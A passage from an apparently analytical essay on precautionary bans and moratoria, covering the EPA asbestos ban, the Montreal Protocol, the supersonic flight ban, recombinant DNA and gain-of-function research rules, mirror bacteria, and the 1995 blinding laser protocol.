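In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement. According to the U.S. Code's *Prioritization, risk evaluation, and regulation of chemical substances and mixtures* (2019), the EPA must now regulate a chemical that poses an unreasonable risk until it "no longer presents such risk". The agency decides whether a risk is unreasonable without looking at costs, and considers costs and substitutes only when it chooses a remedy.

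In March 2024 the EPA used the amended law to ban the remaining known uses of chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos that companies were still importing. The main users were chlorine manufacturers, whose older plants rely on asbestos diaphragms. Some of these plants have up to twelve years to convert, while sellers of replacement car brakes had six months. The rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

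The EPA announced in 2025 that it would reconsider its ban on chrysotile asbestos but dropped the idea that July, according to Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*. Chemical trade associations sued because they thought the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and several health groups sued because they thought it did not go far enough. Olin, one of the few American companies that had used chrysotile, dropped its own suit in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* reports that the company preferred to pursue a request for two more years and was already working on other ways to make chlorine. At the hearing in June, the government's lawyer argued that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical, according to ADAO (2026), one of the health groups that had sued.

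On 19 November 2026 Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, dismissed every challenge without deciding that question, because none of the challengers had shown standing, a concrete injury that entitles someone to sue. The trade associations had barely addressed standing in their opening brief, and the union, as Gelman recounts, had described thousands of exposed workers without naming one. The ban therefore remains in force, but no court has approved the reasoning behind it.

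Other chemical bans look less secure. In September 2026 a different panel of the same court threw out the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. The judges found errors of law and a lack of substantial evidence, according to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026). Congress kept the substantial evidence standard when it amended the law in 2016, and *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) calls it more rigorous than the standard that usually applies to federal agencies. The amendment made it easier for the EPA to ban a chemical once it has proven a risk, but did not make the risk easier to prove.

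### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They are not poisonous in ordinary use and do not burn, which made them much safer in a kitchen than the gases they replaced. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone there. Ozone shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. No safeguard on a spray can could prevent this damage, because the can worked by releasing the gas.

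The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed a treaty in Montreal to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. They soon tightened it to a full phase-out, due by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped developing countries convert their factories. The treaty also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, so a government that stayed out had little to gain. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

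In 1992 the parties adopted a two-part test for exempting an "essential use" from the deadline. The use must be necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society", and there must be no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Using CFCs in hairspray fails the first part. Refrigeration might pass the first part, since people need to keep food and vaccines cold, but it fails the second because other coolants work. Asthma inhalers passed both parts for years because patients needed them, and drug companies had to develop a new propellant and test it in people before they could replace the CFCs.

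A country had to apply for each exemption. A technical panel reviewed the request, and the parties then approved a quantity for a limited time. The country still had to reduce emissions as far as was economically feasible and use recycled stocks first. The exemptions shrank as new inhalers reached the market, and the last ones for inhalers ended in the mid-2010s. The 1989 asbestos rule also required applicants to justify a waiver, but the Montreal parties set their rules by treaty and did not have to defend them before the Fifth Circuit.

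Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol bans. In January 2023 a UN-backed scientific panel projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and by about 2040 over most of the world. There has been some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Monitoring stations could detect the cheating because the gas mixes into the atmosphere, where they can measure it without anyone's permission.

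The availability of substitutes only partly explains this success. Spray-can makers could easily switch to other propellants or to pumps, but the main replacements for refrigeration were not on the market in 1987. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had cut back its research on them around 1980 because nobody would pay more for a new coolant while the old one was cheap and legal. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market. The EPA's theory in the asbestos case, that a ban would bring about substitutes, proved correct for CFCs. It helped that companies had already identified promising chemicals and that the phase-out gave them time.

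Smith's warning about substitutes applies here too. Many of the replacements are HFCs, which are harmless to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed to cut HFCs as well.

### Supersonic flight

An aircraft that flies faster than sound produces a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent jets over Oklahoma City for six months to find out whether residents would get used to the booms. After more than 1,200 of them, about a quarter of the people it surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land without special permission.

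Designers did not then know how to build a supersonic airliner without a loud boom, so limiting speed was a simple way to limit noise. The ban cost little because Congress had already stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the Anglo-French Concorde could make its money over the Atlantic. The ban remained in place after Concorde retired in 2003.

By then engineers had learned more about controlling the boom. One approach is to shape the aircraft so that its shock waves do not merge into a loud bang. Another is to fly high and only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so the shock wave can bend upwards before it reaches anyone. In January 2025 the company Boom Supersonic broke the sound barrier over California, with permission, and reported that no boom reached the ground. Without that permission the flight would have been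 illegal, however quiet it was.

The CFC ban and the supersonic ban had opposite effects on invention because of what each prohibited. A company that invented a coolant without CFCs could sell it at once, but one that invented a quiet supersonic airliner still could not fly it across the country at full speed. A noise limit would have given designers a target, but in 1973 nobody knew what the limit should be, so a moratorium might have been better.

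In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the speed ban within 180 days and replace it with an interim noise standard, with a permanent one to follow within two years. An executive order does not itself change the regulation, so the FAA still had to write new rules and decide how much noise is acceptable. NASA built an experimental aircraft, the X-59, to help answer that question, and first flew it in October 2025. Its designers aim to turn the boom into a quiet thump. NASA plans to fly it over American towns and ask residents what they think of the sound, much as the FAA did in Oklahoma City.

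## Research pauses that became permit systems, from 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting a piece of DNA out of one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Certain enzymes cut DNA at particular sequences and leave loose ends that stick to any other piece cut the same way. Researchers usually put the joined DNA into a bacterium, which copied it every time it divided, so they could grow billions of copies of a frog gene overnight. Companies later used the method to make human insulin.

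The usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria got into someone's intestines, and Berg put the experiment off.

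In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The group, which included the inventors of the recombinant DNA technique, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter urged caution about adding ordinary animal genes but did not ask scientists to put it off.

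The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA called for a conditional pause, to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. It acknowledged that the request was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. It probably helped that few laboratories could yet do the work, and that the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so nobody had to wait long.

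### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, so the discussion was about accidents. Many of the scientists wanted to resume their research. Then a group of lawyers told them an injured technician could sue, and the next day most participants voted for restrictions.

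In May 1975, the National Academy of Sciences approved the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The conference participants had agreed that most of the work should resume behind physical and biological barriers. Precautions would be strictest at the start and change as people learned more. The participants considered a few experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

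The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They forbade six kinds of work:

- cloning DNA from the more dangerous human pathogens and from some tumour viruses;
- cloning genes for potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom;
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species;
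- giving microbes a drug resistance they do not acquire naturally, if it could undermine treatment;
- releasing recombinant organisms into the environment;
- growing more than ten litres of recombinant organisms known to make harmful products, unless NIH approved an exception.

The first four kinds of experiment could have created a new disease or made an existing one harder to treat. The last two would have defeated containment, either by abandoning it or by requiring it to hold far more organisms.

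Everything else required a set level of physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, starting with P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful habits. P2 banned pipetting by mouth, and P4 required airlocks and sealed cabinets. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The middle standard, EK2, required that no more than one cell in 100 million be able to maintain the foreign DNA in natural conditions. To meet it, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss disabled genes in a strain of bacteria so that it needed nutrients that the gut does not supply.

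Neither barrier was enough alone. A 100-millilitre flask can hold about 100 billion bacteria, so even under EK2 as many as 1,000 might survive a spill. NIH therefore combined the two barriers according to how dangerous it guessed an experiment was. DNA from primates needed P4 with EK2, or P3 with a better-tested strain, because a virus hidden in primate cells was the most likely to infect people. DNA from adult frogs needed only P2 with EK2.

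These rules allowed research with safeguards, apart from a short list of banned experiments. At first they bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), though companies mostly followed them voluntarily. Even grant holders did not always comply. In 1977 a team in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene in a carrier that NIH had not yet certified, and destroyed the clones after realising this.

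### How NIH relaxed the rules

NIH relaxed the guidelines after researchers tested the fears behind them. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in gut infections reviewed the evidence on K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. After decades in laboratories, it could barely live in people. When volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared within days. Researchers had also tried to make it dangerous by adding genes from disease-causing strains, and had failed.

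NIH scientists ran a more direct test. They put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice inside a P4 laboratory. This was the second type of experiment in Berg's letter, and the scientists chose polyoma because it would show any effect quickly. The mice did not become infected. Critics replied that some forms of the DNA did cause infection when injected without the bacteria, and that one virus could not represent all viruses. Still, the result was strong evidence against the accident that had worried people most.

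NIH lowered many containment levels at the end of 1978 and exempted some experiments altogether. By the early 1980s most work with K-12 needed only ordinary laboratory practice. In 1982 NIH removed the remaining prohibitions, so researchers could ask permission for work that had been banned. Bernard Talbot, an official at one of the institutes, wrote in 1983 that the risks of the research were still hypothetical.

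Outdoor releases took longer. In 1983 NIH approved a field trial of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost, but a federal court stopped it because NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects. Researchers carried out the first such trials in 1987. Studying a weakened gut bacterium in a sealed room is little help in predicting how a hardy soil bacterium will behave in a field.

The 1976 guidelines, amended many times, have lasted fifty years. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and requires less paperwork for low-risk work. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the draft would cover unmodified human pathogens. NIH has evidently learned from experience that whether an experiment uses recombinant DNA is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous.

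### Gain-of-function research from 2012 to 2024

The gain-of-function research that worries regulators makes a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading. Scientists do it to prepare vaccines and to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2012, two groups published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. Flu researchers then observed a year-long moratorium, as Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

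In 2014, government laboratories may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. That October, the US government stopped funding experiments intended to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but NIH later allowed ten of them to resume.

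In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a framework under which a panel would review proposals likely to create an enhanced version of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The department could fund the work if its benefits justified the risks, the laboratory could do it safely and no safer method would answer the same question. This was again a permit system, but it relied on funding officials to identify the proposals that needed review. In its first five years the panel reviewed only three projects. It never saw the bat coronavirus experiments that NIH helped to fund in Wuhan, because NIH had decided that they did not meet the criteria for review.

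After COVID-19, many people thought that decision was indefensible. In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that it was narrower than an earlier proposal. Research that revived extinct pathogens would receive the closest scrutiny. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's rules as too weak, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

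### The 2025 order and the 2026 funding ban

The day before, President Trump issued an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). He accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight, suspended federal funding for such work, and ordered a replacement policy within 120 days. The replacement policy took more than 14 months.

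The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, forbids federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". A project falls under the ban if it meets both parts of a test. First, it must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, or carry a substantial risk of doing so:

1. making an agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity or vaccines against it;
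3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable or better at spreading;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making hosts more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Second, it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals.

If a project merely could lead to one of these outcomes, an independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. The researchers must submit a plan with safeguards that prevent dangerous gain-of-function research, rather than a plan for doing it safely. So the government bans the core activity whatever safeguards a laboratory offers, and runs a permit system for borderline projects.

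It is hard to tell exactly which research the policy bans. Suppose a team grows tuberculosis bacteria with a new drug until a few survive, then reads their DNA to learn how resistance develops. This experiment produces the third outcome, but whether the government may fund it depends on how much damage the bacteria could do, given that other drugs might still kill them. The policy also says that reviewers should weigh the possible value of new treatments against the harm, so the definition of what is banned includes a judgment about benefits. About half of the 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), though the disease spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

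Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 rules, thought the new ones could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in facilities and training instead. In the first section's terms, he thinks m is high enough to make a ban unnecessary. The accidents of 2014 are evidence against that view, though none started an outbreak.

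Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to write guidance. Suspended projects cannot resume until the guidance and the review board are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The ban does not cover privately funded work, but institutions that receive federal life-science money must report such work if it meets the definition. The ban also does not forbid designing a dangerous agent purely on a computer, unless the project involves a foreign country or organisation on a restricted list.

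In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of NIH called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. It is the first under that name, but the 1976 guidelines had already forbidden researchers to add certain kinds of drug resistance to microbes or make plant diseases more virulent. NIH dropped those prohibitions six years later.

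### The proposal not to build mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost entirely uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years.

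In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and might not react properly to a mirror bacterium. Viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, and many enzymes that break down bacteria would not fit it. It could still grow if it found enough nutrients that have no mirror-image form, such as glycerol. The scientists feared that it might infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment, where nobody could remove it. Some had previously worked towards making a mirror cell, with a grant from the US National Science Foundation.

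They proposed that nobody build mirror bacteria unless convincing evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They did not want to stop work on mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can make small mirror molecules without any mirror organism, so there is already another way to get much of the benefit.

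The synthetic biologist John Glass said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). There is less agreement about where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make long mirror proteins much cheaper to produce, but it is also one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. A ban that covered only whole mirror organisms would let laboratories finish nearly all the preparatory work.

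UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025. The American policy of July 2026 went further in that it withholds funding, but it covers mirror organisms only in a footnote to the first of its seven outcomes. As of September 2026 no government had passed a law against the research, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was needed yet, according to Huxiu.

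### When a pause can produce evidence

With the invented figures in the first section, a moratorium was worthwhile because it would reveal whether safeguards worked. The recombinant DNA pause and the strict rules after it were unusually good at revealing this, because researchers could weaken the bacteria, count survivors and infect mice in a sealed room, and a failed test would probably have harmed few people. Later calls for moratoria on embryo editing and AI development have often cited Asilomar, but the precedent supports them only to the extent that similar tests are likely to be possible.

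In gain-of-function research, scientists can measure how a virus spreads between ferrets, but they cannot safely test how it spreads between people. Physical containment has to work every time. Forty years of records show how often laboratories have accidents, but not how bad the worst one would be. That may be why the government has moved from a pause to permits and then to a ban without any decisive experiment in between.

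The most informative test of how dangerous mirror bacteria are would require making them. Scientists can learn something beforehand by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, or by growing ordinary bacteria on nutrients that a mirror cell could use. If those experiments suggested that mirror bacteria would starve or that immune systems would destroy them, the case for a ban would weaken considerably. But researchers could not confirm that a disabled strain like Curtiss's was safe without building it, and once it existed, someone else could try to repair it.

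Federal grants gave the government strong control in all three cases because American biologists depend heavily on them. This kind of control works best while a technology has no commercial use. By the late 1970s companies wanted to use recombinant DNA to make insulin, and NIH had to rely on them to comply voluntarily. No company sells anything that needs a mirror bacterium, so few people would lose much from a funding ban now. A wealthy donor or another government could still fund the work.

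Restraint is also easier for now because few laboratories are capable of the work. Within a few years of the first recombinant DNA experiments, a competent biology department could do them, so a lasting ban would have had to cover many people. Building a mirror cell would require making hundreds of different mirror proteins and getting them to work together, and only a few groups, in countries including the United States and China, have the skills to attempt even parts of this. As methods for making mirror molecules for medicine improve, more laboratories will come within reach of building a mirror cell.

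## The ban on blinding laser weapons, 1986 to 1998

Governments banned blinding lasers when the weapons were much closer to use than mirror bacteria are now. By the summer of 1995, a Chinese company was advertising one and the US Army had ordered another. That October, before either was in wide use, states agreed on a protocol banning blinding laser weapons.

Armies had used other lasers for about thirty years. A rangefinder bounces a pulse of light off a target to measure its distance, and a target designator marks the target with a spot that a guided bomb can follow. Many of these devices emit near-infrared light, which is invisible but passes through the front of the eye. The eye focuses the beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, making the light about 100,000 times as intense. The beam burns the retina or bursts its blood vessels, and doctors cannot repair the damage.

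Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) describes a 19-year-old German who saw a red flash and lost part of his sight while watching an American tank on manoeuvres from about 25 metres away. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, but it acknowledged that no technical line separated lasers that help aim other weapons from lasers that are weapons themselves, because their wavelengths and power levels overlap.

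### The first proposals and the American legal opinion

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973 (Arkin, 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). It tried again in 1986, this time with Switzerland, at an international Red Cross conference, which governments also attend. Their draft resolution suggested that using lasers to blind people might already be illegal. Louise Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and took part in the later negotiations. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), she recalls that a few states with an interest in the weapons opposed the wording, while most others thought such weapons were science fiction.

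In September 1988 the US Army's chief lawyer, Hugh Overholt, signed an opinion that soldiers could lawfully use lasers to blind the enemy (ICRC, *United States, Memorandum of Law*, 1988). The law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but states had never agreed on what counted as unnecessary. Overholt considered laser injuries "more humane" than those from shell fragments, mines and grenades, which also blind people and often kill them. He added that no rule requires a wound to heal by the end of the war.

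Overholt also argued that Sweden's failed proposals showed blinding was lawful, since nobody would need a new rule against something already illegal. This argument is weak because states often write a specific rule to settle doubts about a general one, and Sweden later gave that reason for wanting a protocol.

Overholt's best argument was that the ban was inconsistent. A laser aimed at a tank may lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, so it seems odd to forbid aiming the same laser at a soldier walking ten metres away. He claimed that no other rule of war made such a distinction, but the St Petersburg Declaration, as lawyers now read it, makes a similar one between vehicles and individual soldiers.

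### The four expert meetings, 1989 to 1991

The ICRC had meanwhile found articles about anti-personnel lasers in military magazines. In June 1989 it brought together engineers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers to find out whether the threat was real. They recommended further study, and a smaller group met in mid-1990 to examine the technology and the injuries. That year, medical experts estimated that a quarter to half of soldiers fighting without eye protection would suffer damage that reduced their sight. Goggles could block a known wavelength, but designers could build a laser that emitted several.

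Opponents of a ban said that blindness was no worse than other war injuries, so the third meeting, in November 1990, compared them. Studies of past wars suggested that conventional weapons permanently incapacitated about one casualty in ten, while 60% recovered completely. Campaigners said that permanent damage from a laser weapon was virtually inevitable, but accident records suggest that this was somewhat exaggerated. In a study of 180 accidental laser eye injuries in the United States between 1964 and 1994, which Human Rights Watch cites, roughly 70% involved some permanent loss of function. These injuries were still far more likely to last than ordinary wounds. Not all of the injured people were blind, but a weapon would probably do more damage than a laboratory accident.

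Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended the final meeting, in April 1991, in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether blinding with lasers was already illegal, but the great majority wanted a specific rule. They suggested adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that deals with different weapons in separate protocols.

### The American reversal

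Governments agreed to review the 1980 convention because of landmines, and Sweden had to press hard for the review to be open to other subjects. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser protocol and only the United States opposed one. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

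That spring the Chinese arms company Norinco marketed a "Portable Laser Disturber", the ZM-87, at arms fairs. The company wrote in its sales leaflet that one of the weapon's main uses was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, and it claimed that the weapon could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres. The American weapon, the Laser Countermeasure System, was mounted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to attack optical equipment, but the army said it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). Doswald-Beck thinks these two products helped the campaign because officials could no longer believe that such weapons were far in the future.

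Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes in May 1995, and members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in support of a ban. On 31 August the army signed a $16.8 million contract for 50 of the rifle-mounted lasers and 25 low-power training versions. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would prohibit lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and would support a treaty against them. The wording seemed to allow the new weapon, but Perry's deputy cancelled it on 5 October.

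*Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) reports that Perry had found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of warfare. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said that many people were uncomfortable with it and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements". By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on such laser weapons without fully fielding any. The weapons needed a clear line of sight and worked poorly in smoke, and a gunner could not easily tell whether he had hit anyone. Peters attended the negotiations for Human Rights Watch and wrote its 1995 report, so her low opinion of the weapons is unsurprising, but Lodal worked for the government that had been developing them.

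### The protocol, article by article

The conference opened in Vienna in September 1995. Landmines took up most of its time, and the committee chairman set aside only four half-day sessions for lasers. States adopted the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, the fourth protocol to the 1980 convention, on 13 October.

Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have let designers avoid the ban by giving a weapon a second purpose. The American delegation said one blinding function would be enough for the ban to apply, and the ICRC persuaded delegates to write this into the text. The article protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses.

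The protocol also forbids parties to transfer such weapons to any state or armed group. Austria proposed this because a party might otherwise supply a country that had not joined. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four others objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. US Defense Secretary William Perry nevertheless wrote in 1996 that the Pentagon did not intend to pay to develop weapons it could not use, so a ban on use can also discourage development.

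**Article 2** permits all other military lasers but requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training. Some delegates suggested that these precautions could include eye-safe rangefinders. An earlier draft would have forbidden soldiers to blind people deliberately with any laser, including a rangefinder. Britain and the United States feared war crimes charges against soldiers who blinded someone by accident, and Britain said it would have to restrict its ordinary lasers, which would reduce accuracy. Germany replied that delegates should worry about potential victims, not potential war criminals. The fear seems overstated, since the draft exempted accidents and courts often have to decide whether someone acted deliberately, but the two governments got the provision dropped.

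Article 3 exempts blinding that is "an incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use. In informal talks one evening, a few delegations added that this includes lasers used "against optical equipment". A laser aimed at a camera overloads the sensor without having to hit anyone's eye, but one aimed at binoculars passes through the glass without damaging it and destroys the eye of the person looking through them.

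Doswald-Beck argues that no one could call this injury incidental. Arkin, who worked as a consultant to Human Rights Watch, concluded that the protocol's wording prohibits only lasers used against the naked eye. Arkin's reading fits the text better, because Article 1 itself leaves out people looking through binoculars, regardless of what Article 3 exempts. But government conduct at the time fits Doswald-Beck's reading, since the United States cancelled a weapon that it had officially designed to attack optics.

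Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision with no prospect of recovery. It counts a disability as serious if the victim's visual acuity is below 20/200 with both eyes open, meaning they cannot make out at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 200. Because the test uses both eyes, a soldier blinded in only one eye does not count as blind. John Marshall, an expert on laser injuries, warned delegates that acuity was the wrong measure. Acuity tests measure blur, such as that caused by a cataract, but a laser destroys patches of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number so that they could tell whether anyone had broken the rule, and one added that its weapons designers needed a number too.

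The articles together treat different lasers as follows:

| Laser | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Rangefinder or target designator | Lawful, although it can blind, if the army takes precautions |
| Dazzler, designed to impair sight briefly | Lawful, because the intended effect is temporary |
| Laser designed to disable cameras and sensors | Lawful, even if it accidentally blinds someone |
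| Laser designed to blind people using binoculars | Disputed |
| Laser designed to blind the naked eye permanently | Illegal to use or transfer, lawful to make and store |
| Laser designed to burn aircraft or people | Not covered, unless blinding is also one of its combat functions |

Dazzlers are the hardest of these to distinguish from the banned weapons. A beam that dazzles someone a kilometre away may blind someone much closer. Bengt Anderberg and Myron Wolbarsht, two laser experts quoted by Human Rights Watch, wrote in 1992 that dazzling a person in daylight without permanent damage was almost impossible. Some later dazzlers measure the distance to the target and reduce their power at close range. The protocol does not explicitly require this feature, but a state that left it out might struggle to show that it had taken all feasible precautions.

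Article 1 bans laser weapons based on what they were designed to do, whereas the general purpose criterion for chemicals depends on what the holder intends. A soldier who deliberately aims a rangefinder at someone's eyes is therefore not using a banned weapon. Doswald-Beck and Peters both argue that Article 2 still prohibits commanders from ordering this. That seems right, because Article 2 requires all feasible precautions against blinding people, and an order to blind someone would violate that requirement.

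### Why states agreed

Delegates talked most about cruelty. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a later study of the conference records, quotes speakers who called the weapons inhumane and abhorrent. Switzerland told the conference that nobody had ever lost a war "by remaining human". The ICRC had sent governments a brochure with a picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Such appeals probably worked well on the many countries that had no laser weapons to give up. They had not persuaded the United States, which had known the medical evidence for years.

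Another worry was that the weapons would spread. The ICRC told delegates that a blinding laser would "cost no more than an ordinary rifle". The American weapon was expected to cost between $85,000 and $100,000, so the ICRC was forecasting the price under mass production. The forecast was reasonable, because the cost of a given output from laser diodes had fallen by a factor of fifteen between 1989 and 1993. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, warned of terrorists. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, had reportedly planned to attack a police building with a laser but gave up when the laser broke down.

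A treaty cannot bind a cult, but it can keep arms companies from making thousands of portable weapons that a cult might buy or steal. It has little effect on lasers sold for other purposes. According to a Pentagon plan for 1996, many commercial lasers could endanger the naked eye at up to three nautical miles. Some use of lasers to blind people was therefore likely, however well armies obeyed the ban.

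The risk of proliferation also weakened the case for keeping the weapons. Experts at the 1991 meeting predicted that rich countries would have them to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years. The US Marine Corps feared that enemy lasers would stop its troops from using binoculars or even looking towards the enemy. An army that relied on pilots and gunsights had more to lose from such weapons than one that did not. A Pentagon spokesman, explaining why it had cancelled its own laser, mentioned the chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading.

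Finally, states lost little by agreeing. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict, also judged that blinding lasers had limited military value. Armies had other ways to disable soldiers, and the protocol let them keep the lasers they valued. In the first section's terms, B was small and E was close to zero because nobody had to pay for inspections. This best explains why the United States changed its position, since the weapon was just as cruel in January 1995 as in September. Revulsion at blinding must also have mattered, because low military value does not explain why delegates singled out this weapon from all those of little use.

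### The objection that burning is allowed

The Just Security guest post *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* calls it an anomaly that states may still use lasers that burn people to death, and asks whether it is really better to be dead than blind. It objects that the ICRC's campaign described blind people as virtually unable to work or live independently, when many live happy and productive lives. It also argues that the ban wrote the science of its time into law, although artificial eyes are improving. It favors judging every weapon by its effects and by general principles, such as avoiding unnecessary suffering.

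He is right that blindness is not worse than death, and some campaigners did exaggerate how helpless blind people are. But Peters notes that rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and many of the rest recover. An army that replaced rifles with blinding lasers would spare some soldiers who would have died, but it would permanently blind others who would have healed.

Suppose that bullets hit 100 soldiers, killing 25 and permanently disabling ten. If lasers hit the same 100 and permanently damaged the sight of 70, as in the accident figures, there would be 25 fewer deaths and 60 more lasting disabilities. Someone who cares mainly about preventing deaths could prefer lasers if they replaced bullets, but armies did not plan to use them that way. Human Rights Watch argued that soldiers would blind an enemy and then shoot him, in which case the laser would not prevent his death.

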